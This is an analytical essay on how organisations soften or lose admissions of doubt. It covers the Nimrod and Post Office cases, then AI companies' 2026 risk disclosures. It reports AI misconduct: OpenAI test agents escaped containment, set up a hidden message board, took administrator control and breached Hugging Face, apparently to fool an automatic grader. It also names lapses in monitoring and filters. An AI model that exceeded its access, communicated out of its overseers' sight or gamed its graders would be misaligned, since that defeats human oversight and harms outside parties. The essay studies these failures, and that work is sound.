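Anthropic was quite specific about the four break-ins. In one, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Companies have a legal reason to report such events. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had described security failures as something that might happen when it had already discovered one. Companies have no similar legal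 reason to report a puzzling test result that has hurt nobody. Three missing log files in 200 runs, for example, would probably not matter enough to investors for a lawyer to include them in a disclosure.

Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is reassuring only to the extent that the company would have been likely to find such evidence, and it warned in the same prospectus that its ability to measure such behavior may be declining. An investor would need to know how good the tests were when they were run, which is the kind of detail a broad warning omits.

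Commentators disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company played down the danger "quite a lot", treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. A sentence Ortutay quotes supports the point about the passive voice. Anthropic wrote that AI systems are most dangerous if "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy", without saying who would allow it, though Anthropic is one of the few companies that decide how much autonomy these systems get. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that the public needs its own prospectus because the filing covers what investors might lose and has little about everyone else.

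According to an article from The State of AI, the company is in an awkward legal position however it presents the risk. If it described the risk as its own researchers do, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a signed admission that the product may be catastrophically dangerous. If it understated the risk, it would contradict Hubinger, an alignment science lead who has spoken publicly under his own name. A general warning is a middle course that protects the company against a claim that it hid the danger, without committing it to any statement about a particular model it sells.

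Anthropic was much more definite in an April report on one model, Mythos Preview, which concluded that the model has no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted by Redwood Research. This does not contradict what the company told investors, because the report concerns a model in April and the statement to investors concerns what may happen later. Still, it is odd that the company expressed uncertainty to people buying shares but confidence in a report about whether a particular model was safe.

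### The hazards left open on the Nimrod

Admitting a gap in understanding can also delay a customer's approval. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a duct carrying very hot air.

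In the early 2000s the Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod that should have caught this danger. It was a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser, and a project team at the ministry was responsible for accepting the result.

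BAE was supposed to list the aircraft's hazards, rate each one and confirm that it was under control. When it handed over the work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning not fully dealt with, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning it had not rated the risk. The hot duct was in both groups. For many open hazards, BAE had added only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

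"Open" and "unclassified" are fairly honest labels, unlike NASA's "in-family". Anyone who read BAE's reports could have seen that much of the analysis was missing. But QinetiQ's staff supported the work without reading any of them, and the ministry's team did not ask the questions that would have revealed the gap. The ministry's team later rated the remaining hazards itself, on a basis Haddon-Cave considered badly flawed, and recorded the risk of a fire at the duct as "tolerable".

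Haddon-Cave thought almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. But in that time the aircraft had aged, and the air force had added air-to-air refueling in 1982, during the Falklands War.

BAE did not know that the duct would start a fire, but it knew that it had not properly checked. By hiding the share of hazards they had left open, its staff also hid that they did not know what those hazards could do. Telling the ministry, its customer, in 2004 would probably have meant more unpaid work and a later acceptance date. The ministry would have been annoyed, but it could have sent someone to inspect the duct.

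### A computer system that courts heard was robust

British post offices are mostly run by self-employed sub-postmasters, whose contracts made them liable for missing money. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and maintained for the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often suspected theft. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

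English law made it difficult for sub-postmasters to blame the computer. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament removed this requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters had to cast doubt on Horizon, but Fujitsu held the records that might have helped them do so. The burden of proof was similarly reversed for Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, but they had their own data.

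Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a judge concluded that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects" and ruled against Castleton, who also had to pay about £321,000 in legal costs. He went bankrupt.

Fujitsu's records were properly disclosed only when 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court. The records included a log of known errors and thousands of tickets in which support staff had described faults. Mr Justice Fraser examined many of these in his judgment of December 2019, and one set from 2001 shows how staff could dismiss a fault without explaining it. Sub-postmasters had reported "phantom transactions", sales that appeared on the screen though nobody had made them, and visiting engineers saw this happen. A Fujitsu specialist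 had a terminal left on overnight and recorded what looked like touches on the screen when nobody was there. He suspected the screen itself, but later closed the ticket as "no fault in product", reasoning that nobody had proved that phantom transactions occurred when user error could be ruled out.

Nobody had proved user error either. The ticket should have ended with "cause unknown", which the sub-postmaster's lawyer could have shown to a court. Instead, a later search of Fujitsu's records for product faults would have missed it. Fraser rejected the specialist's conclusion as contrary to the evidence in the ticket.

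Other records concern a fault that Fujitsu and the Post Office understood. In 2010 they discovered that a new version of Horizon could make a discrepancy disappear from a branch's screen while it remained in the central accounts. The bug had affected about 60 branches. Notes of a meeting between the two organizations list reasons for caution about telling branches, including that it might affect current court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". That October, the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. The prosecution told the jury that Horizon was robust and did not disclose the bug, and Misra was sent to prison while pregnant.

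The 2010 bug could not have caused Misra's shortfall, because the Post Office had suspended her two years before introducing the new version. The bug was still relevant, because the prosecution had relied on the system's general reliability. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021.

Calling Horizon robust also did not settle the question before these courts, which was whether it had caused a particular shortfall. Suppose that every month a bug corrupts the accounts of 1 branch in 10,000, while theft or a clerk's mistake leaves money missing in 2 branches in 10,000. Horizon would be right about 99.99% of branches but would cause one in three shortfalls. At the High Court, the Post Office's expert argued statistically that bugs could account for only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser did not accept this argument. He found that the version of Horizon in use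 until 2010 was not remotely robust, and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry into the affair, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors. Even so, the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams also heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

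### Hiding a fact and hiding ignorance

Sub-postmasters were left without evidence in both the phantom transactions case and the 2010 bug case, but the two differ in law. People knew about the 2010 bug and withheld that knowledge, so a court can ask who attended the meeting and who saw the notes. Nobody knew what caused the phantom transactions. The specialist may have believed his own conclusion, and a Post Office lawyer who relied on "no fault in product" would have been repeating a false statement in good faith.

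Fraud law deals poorly with this kind of good faith. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The directors of a tram company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. They won because they had honestly believed what they said. Under this test, someone who has read five levels of reassuring summaries probably has an honest belief, although someone who vouches for a system without having thought about it may be reckless.

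Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts were legal. In a 2015 case over that statement, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share registration can mislead investors if the company leaves out how little it did to form that opinion. One example the court gave was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, an AI company that tells investors "we believe our model is safe" might be liable if it left out that its engineers had found a serious behaviour they could not explain.

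To win such a case, investors would have to identify specific facts about what the company had not checked. The engineer's memo would be the best evidence, so the rule gives a company a reason to disclose the memo but also a reason to prefer that it had never been written. Banks' validators face less of this conflict, because an examiner would find it suspicious if they stated no limitations. That arrangement seems more promising, but it depends on examiners reading the file, which the customer and its adviser on the Nimrod did not do.

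### The claim that the "black box" problem was solved

Someone who gives a legislature a false assurance about AI in general may face almost no consequences. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, sent the committee *Written evidence on Large Language Models* (Andreessen Horowitz). The firm argued for open-source AI, whose code and parameters anyone can download, and warned against overbearing regulation.

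The firm also responded to the complaint that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow. It told the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this guaranteed the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the passage and reports that the firm made the same claim that year in a briefing to the US president. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the briefing.

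The claim was false, and it seems to confuse two of Burrell's sources of opacity. Publishing a model's parameters ends the secrecy but does not reveal what the numbers mean. The firm did not say which advancements it meant. Researchers had made real progress on small pieces of networks, but more than a year later *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still described enough unsolved problems to fill a long paper. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the coauthors.

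Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. He did not think it was "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Some critics also blamed researchers for overselling their results. *EIS XIII*, an online critique of Anthropic's interpretability research, suggested that such work had led to the statement. A commenter who agreed with most of the critique thought this was unfair to Anthropic's team.

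Two of the people behind the claim later conceded that it was wrong, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that argues for taking extreme risks from AI seriously. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said he had not proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Unlike BAE and the Fujitsu specialist, he had no hazard list or log to hide. By his own account, he had put his name to a claim about what other people understood without reading it carefully. As far as the site's writers know, none of the signatories has corrected the record with either government.

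The claim does not appear to have persuaded Parliament. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), which introduces the Lords committee's report, mentions the worry that people are building machines "that will exceed our understanding and control". A House of Commons committee wrote in *Governance of AI* (2024) that the "black box" was perhaps AI's most far-reaching challenge.

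Parliament had many other witnesses, and Nanda could reject the claim from general knowledge of the field. A false assurance about one company's system is much harder to rebut. Years before the 2007 trial, Castleton had told the Post Office that something was wrong with Horizon, but he could not open Fujitsu's tickets to prove it.

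## How warning signs moved inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

Fujitsu's tickets became public because 555 people sued, but OpenAI published an account of its own missed warnings within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report, dated August 26, is mostly about security, but it includes a few sentences on what staff had noticed beforehand, enough to trace three warnings part of the way up the company.

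### Three warnings in six weeks

The models were working as agents, each pursuing a task by itself and running commands on a computer. OpenAI meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. On May 12 an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board.

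Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents taking the test were using the software store as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

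The third warning came on July 5, after heavy agent activity crashed the store the night before. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they had found and put a rebuilt version online. They reported one flaw to the software's maker on July 6, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on July 8. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's investigators didn't connect the intrusion to their own agents until July 20, after a new alert the day before. The company disclosed the connection on July 21. In that first announcement, OpenAI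 (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and mentioned none of the three earlier warnings. It isn't clear whether the people who wrote the announcement knew about them.

### "Not apparent to leaders"

OpenAI's main explanation for what went wrong on July 5 was that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

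That sentence contains two claims. If the leaders did not know the board existed, the information never reached them, and a company would fix that by improving how staff pass findings on. If they knew about the board but didn't see why it mattered, a company would fix that by involving people who could recognize its importance.

The first claim is more surprising, because responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. By July 5 at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents using it, yet the leaders handling a break-in at the software that hosted it apparently had not heard. If each group independently had a 50% chance of getting word to those leaders, both would fail a quarter of the time, so this case doesn't prove that the company regularly failed to pass on such news.

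Some commentary goes beyond what OpenAI disclosed. The Next Web, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May" that its models were getting out to the internet. One team knew, which doesn't show that the news reached the rest of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, reads OpenAI's report as showing that a team saw the agents' messages and chose not to tell anyone higher up. That may be right, but OpenAI says only that the team saw the messages. The team could equally have told a manager who did nothing.

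### How each warning failed

A fourth warning became public in September. Months before the breach, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

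The table sets all four warnings against the four ways an admission can fail.

| Warning | Withheld | Softened | Relabelled | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| June 27: scanning traced to a hacking test | Not from the on-call staff, but possibly from leaders | Possible | Likely, as ordinary test activity | Likely |
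| July 5: agents in control of the software store | No, responders opened an incident | No sign of it | Likely, as a software flaw | Yes, on OpenAI's account |
| E-mails about poor monitoring | No | No sign of it | No sign of it | No, executives replied |

We can learn little from the May row because OpenAI has published so little about it. The team may not have found the behaviour very strange. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate on some tasks, and it catches models cheating so often that it calls fighting this "a constant effort". An agent that left a note for another agent, or looked for an answer online, could have seemed like a familiar nuisance, as falling foam did at NASA. The internet access is harder to excuse this way because the agents did not have permission for it.

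On June 27 the staff established that the activity came from ExploitGym, and they seem to have treated that as a sufficient explanation. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so almost any alarm it sets off can be explained innocently. Suppose that agents exceed their limits in 5% of such tests, and that this kind of scanning occurs in all of those but also in 80% of harmless tests. An alert about scanning then raises the probability of a real problem only to about 6%, and letting the test run looks reasonable. Suppose also that agents set up a message board in 90% of the bad tests and 1% of the harmless ones. Finding the board as well raises the probability to about 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which part of the finding people passed on. A manager told only that the alert came from ExploitGym would be reassured, even though the agents' messages to one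 another were cause for concern.

In July the responders' problem was much closer to "it is broken" than to "we don't know why it does this". They had found a break-in and knew of at least one flaw behind it, which could be repaired. In a post published alongside the technical report, OpenAI conceded that the broader implications for containment and alignment were "not yet understood" at that point. Nobody had to admit this to fix the flaw, and the incident could look finished even if nobody did.

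The e-mails fit none of the four categories. The employees told the right people, in writing, and the executives understood them well enough to reply. The closest parallel is the August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters, where officials heard about every known case of O-ring damage and let the flights continue. The employees were warning that the company might fail to notice an unexplained behaviour, whereas the other warnings reported one that someone had already noticed.

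### Explanations for the delay

OpenAI's main explanation is that the behaviour was new. OpenAI wrote that agents can act in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing such behaviour may take specialists from several teams. The July response partly supports this. A security team would naturally ask how an intruder got in and how to keep it out, and the responders did this quickly. Alignment researchers are the people to ask whether a model had developed a habit of evading its limits, and OpenAI gives no sign that anyone asked them before the tests resumed. Still, the lack of a category cannot explain everything, because the June responders described what they had found clearly enough without one.

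A second explanation is that nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. OpenAI now promises to specify which teams must take part in a response to misaligned behaviour, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that these roles were unclear before. In June, for example, on-call staff "advised" that the test could go on, but OpenAI does not say whom they were advising or whether that person had the authority to overrule them. Stopping a test may also have been awkward, since OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt a whole type of evaluation across the company.

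The third explanation seems to deserve the most weight. In July the responders repaired the software without finding out why the agents were attacking it. The rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect, and it didn't change the model that did most of the later damage. That model had been in training while the board and the internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed the model's training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around their limits, which would have taught them to do it more.

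The repair briefly looked sound, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. But the attempts also showed that something was still trying to get out, and within two days of the rebuild agents had found another way out.

A difficulty check of the kind Backus and Little propose would give a mixed answer on whether anyone could have explained the behaviour in July. By late August OpenAI had explained a good part of it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the agents looking for a way around their tasks were the ones facing apparently impossible ones. OpenAI also believes that the note-leaving grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. But the company reached these conclusions after five weeks, with outside advisers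 and a review of millions of training and test runs. The responders had two days and could not have produced the explanation by July 7. They could, however, have recorded the cause as unknown and left the tests off, as OpenAI would now expect in the most severe cases under its new rule on unexplained alerts.

Even after the breach, OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. In July the company said publicly that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the evaluator METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The correction matters because deceiving a grader calls for different remedies than stealing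 answers.

Staff and former staff put more blame on haste. David Robinson, who by Robinson's own account led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and argued in The Atlantic that the company works by trial and error. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. A spokesman responded to the claim that executives ignored the e-mails by saying that OpenAI takes every concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its development, according to a Chinese summary of the Times story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

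The e-mails are good evidence that release dates mattered to executives when they decided how to test models, but weaker evidence about June 27 and July 7, because the model that drove most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. No published evidence shows that the on-call staff had a launch in mind, or that a deadline explains why the tests restarted after two days.

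Earlier, haste may have left the tests poorly watched. OpenAI had tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The two employees had complained about much the same thing, if they meant the same tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June 27 alert had already reached people who investigated it two weeks before the breach.

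### How far hindsight excuses the delay

OpenAI assessed its response to early signals differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, in hindsight, some of those signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, it wrote that they "should have", and named weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings as a contributing cause. OpenAI accepted only in the post that it ought to have responded earlier.

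The appeal to hindsight has some merit. Nobody in May could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI also describes the warnings that came before a breach but not the odd behaviour that led to nothing, and there may have been a great deal of it. Thiokol's engineers needed data from flights without O-ring damage, as well as flights with it, to see the effect of cold. Similarly, readers would need to know how often agents left notes or set off alarms without consequences to judge how much these warnings meant. If staff saw something like this every week, halting each test would have stopped the research.

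Staff did not need to predict the breach to see that agents were on the internet without permission. Wrongly halting a test could waste days of work, whereas an unnecessary message to the head of incident response would have taken a few minutes. The difficulty of predicting the breach is therefore a better defense of the June decision to let the test run than of the leaders' not having heard about the message board by July 5.

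### What remains unpublished

The most important missing document is whatever the May team wrote, if anything. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whether its members found the behaviour puzzling, or whom they told. It also has not given the on-call staff's reasons in June or said whether the leaders in July could see the June findings but did not look. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, which would show how the warnings were lost.

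Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13, after all three internal warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Almost everything the public knows about May and June comes from a few sentences by OpenAI.

Korbak and Balesni, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had worked on its internal investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. The three dispute the company's account. They described a fear of speaking up, which may now extend to employees who know what happened in May.

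State governments may find out more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week the technical report came out, and The Next Web reports that 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents. The May records could show which of the remaining explanations is right. A message to a manager saying "the agents are writing to each other and we don't know why" would mean that the team made a specific admission and someone above them lost it. A closed ticket headed "package store misuse" would suggest relabelling. If there is no record, the team may have kept quiet, mentioned it only in conversation, or never thought it worth reporting.

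## How staff doubts enter AI companies' risk reports

Whatever OpenAI's team wrote in May 2026 remains private, but one set of doubts at Anthropic is better documented. Early that year, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff how close its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was to doing a junior colleague's job. Anthropic published a summary of their answers, and the evaluator METR later learned enough about the original answers to check the summary.

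The summary appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). AI companies write risk reports to present their evidence and arguments about how dangerous their models are. One section covers the risk that AI could automate research and make fields such as AI itself advance too fast for anyone to manage. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it judged Opus 4.6 far from able to do all the work research requires.

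The company's usual tests could no longer determine whether the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored close to the maximum on most of one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out a match. The company therefore based its argument mainly on the survey.

### What 16 people answered

The key question was whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five chose answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant.

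Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. It explained that the five either had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous" in future. The risk report's account of the survey omits all of this. There, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

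But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR this and said the person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An appendix to the updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), proposes saying, more accurately, that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

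The simpler version spread further. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, wrote on its blog that none of the 16 believed the model "could be" such a replacement within three months. That is a stronger claim, because someone who gives an event a 45% chance believes it could happen.

| Stage | What it shows about the 16 answers |
|---|---|
| Survey replies | Eleven chose "unlikely" and five did not |
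| Replies after the messages | Fifteen chose "unlikely" and one never directly answered |
| System card | Five first answered otherwise, then clarified or changed their views |
| Risk report | Nobody believed the model met the threshold |
| SmarterX | Nobody believed the model could replace a junior researcher within three months |

This is a small case of uncertainty absorption, since it changed only one answer in 16. Somebody recorded a missing answer as a "no", much as Fujitsu's specialist wrote "no fault in product" when he had not found the cause of the phantom transactions.

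### Why a unanimous answer would have meant little

Even 16 clear answers of "unlikely" would not have supported a rating of "very low". All 16 participants would have ticked the lowest box whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence in either case. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's framing could have nudged staff toward understating what the model could do, though it did not think it was wrong to explain a survey's purpose. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and it opened by telling staff that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy called for stricter protections. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the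 next 3 months".

METR had a similar worry about the messages, since people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. Contacting only the people who gave alarming answers also corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose that 4 of the 16 thought the model would probably meet the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and ticked the wrong box. Six people would then tick "likely", three of them by mistake. Messages to those six would reduce the count to three, one below the true number, because nobody would contact the person who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake. The error in this example is small, and METR classed the follow-up as a minor issue.

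METR took more seriously the possibility that staff cannot judge such things at all. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those programmers overestimated AI, so the trial is a reason to distrust Anthropic's survey, but not to think that its staff underestimated the model. The survey's 16 participants gave widely different estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity, ranging from 30% to 700%.

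The most important criticism was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anybody outright, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction, and a survey about replacement would not detect this. Anthropic did separately track how fast its models were improving. In February its best estimate, held with "low confidence", was that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

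### What can be said for Anthropic

METR saw no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it had received only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the five answers existed, and had itself told METR about the person who never answered. METR expected the company to correct the sentence, so it removed the objection from its updated review.

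METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the public had used the model to automate a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone.

Its review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident without several uneventful weeks of public use. It also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. Such weeks of public use can justify keeping a model available, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model.

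Anthropic has also made it easier for its own staff to catch a misleading summary. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the company's first trial risk report and published it with an internal review and one from METR. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), technical employees could read the passages removed from the public version. An employee who knows what colleagues said can then compare it with what the company wrote, though the sentence about the survey was still published.

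The survey is evidence of how a company summarizes its staff's doubts, but it doesn't show that anyone hid a lack of understanding of the model. Anthropic asked the 16 staff members to forecast what the model could do, and a person can make that forecast, well or badly, without being able to explain the model. Nobody asked them whether the model did anything they couldn't explain.

### A gap that nobody reported

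In its next risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic disclosed a problem that a better survey would probably not have found. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without the filters. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no one could tell from the absence of alerts whether anyone was misusing the models.

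In February Anthropic had listed these filters among its protections. It now conceded that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". Judging by the published account, this was a failure of monitoring, because nobody had raised a doubt that the report's writers could pass on. Somebody must have applied the setting to contractors' traffic, but may not have realized that it stopped the filters from working on that traffic.

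Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything that people had typed during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. This is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got hired to take part in such exercises. If 20 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random 30 would still have had about an 18% chance of including none of them.

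The company concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. A reader can use this admission to discount the company's other assurances.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty after the models' break-ins during security tests. The change did not lead the company to slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for how much the company had disclosed, but complained that it several times conceded his objections without changing its conclusions.

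The public knows about the disagreement over this rating because Anthropic published the report with a review by another of its models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions. Claude's review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had redacted an incident that was especially informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. A model is a questionable judge of its maker's report on models like itself, as Claude acknowledged, but the review disclosed a disagreement that the rating of "low" would not have revealed on its own.

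A company can also make a doubt matter less by changing the threshold it is judged against. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic thought its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Models assessed that way might well have been counted as crossing the old one.

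### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic also had a threshold for the danger that METR thought the February survey had missed. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses this threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

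In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

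If an estimate of 1.97 could be off by up to 0.3 either way, with every value in that range equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 would be 45%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat. Even so, the company's own figures put the model almost at the threshold, while "not yet" suggests it is safely below.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, and it found that the August report had understated the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended share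 filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

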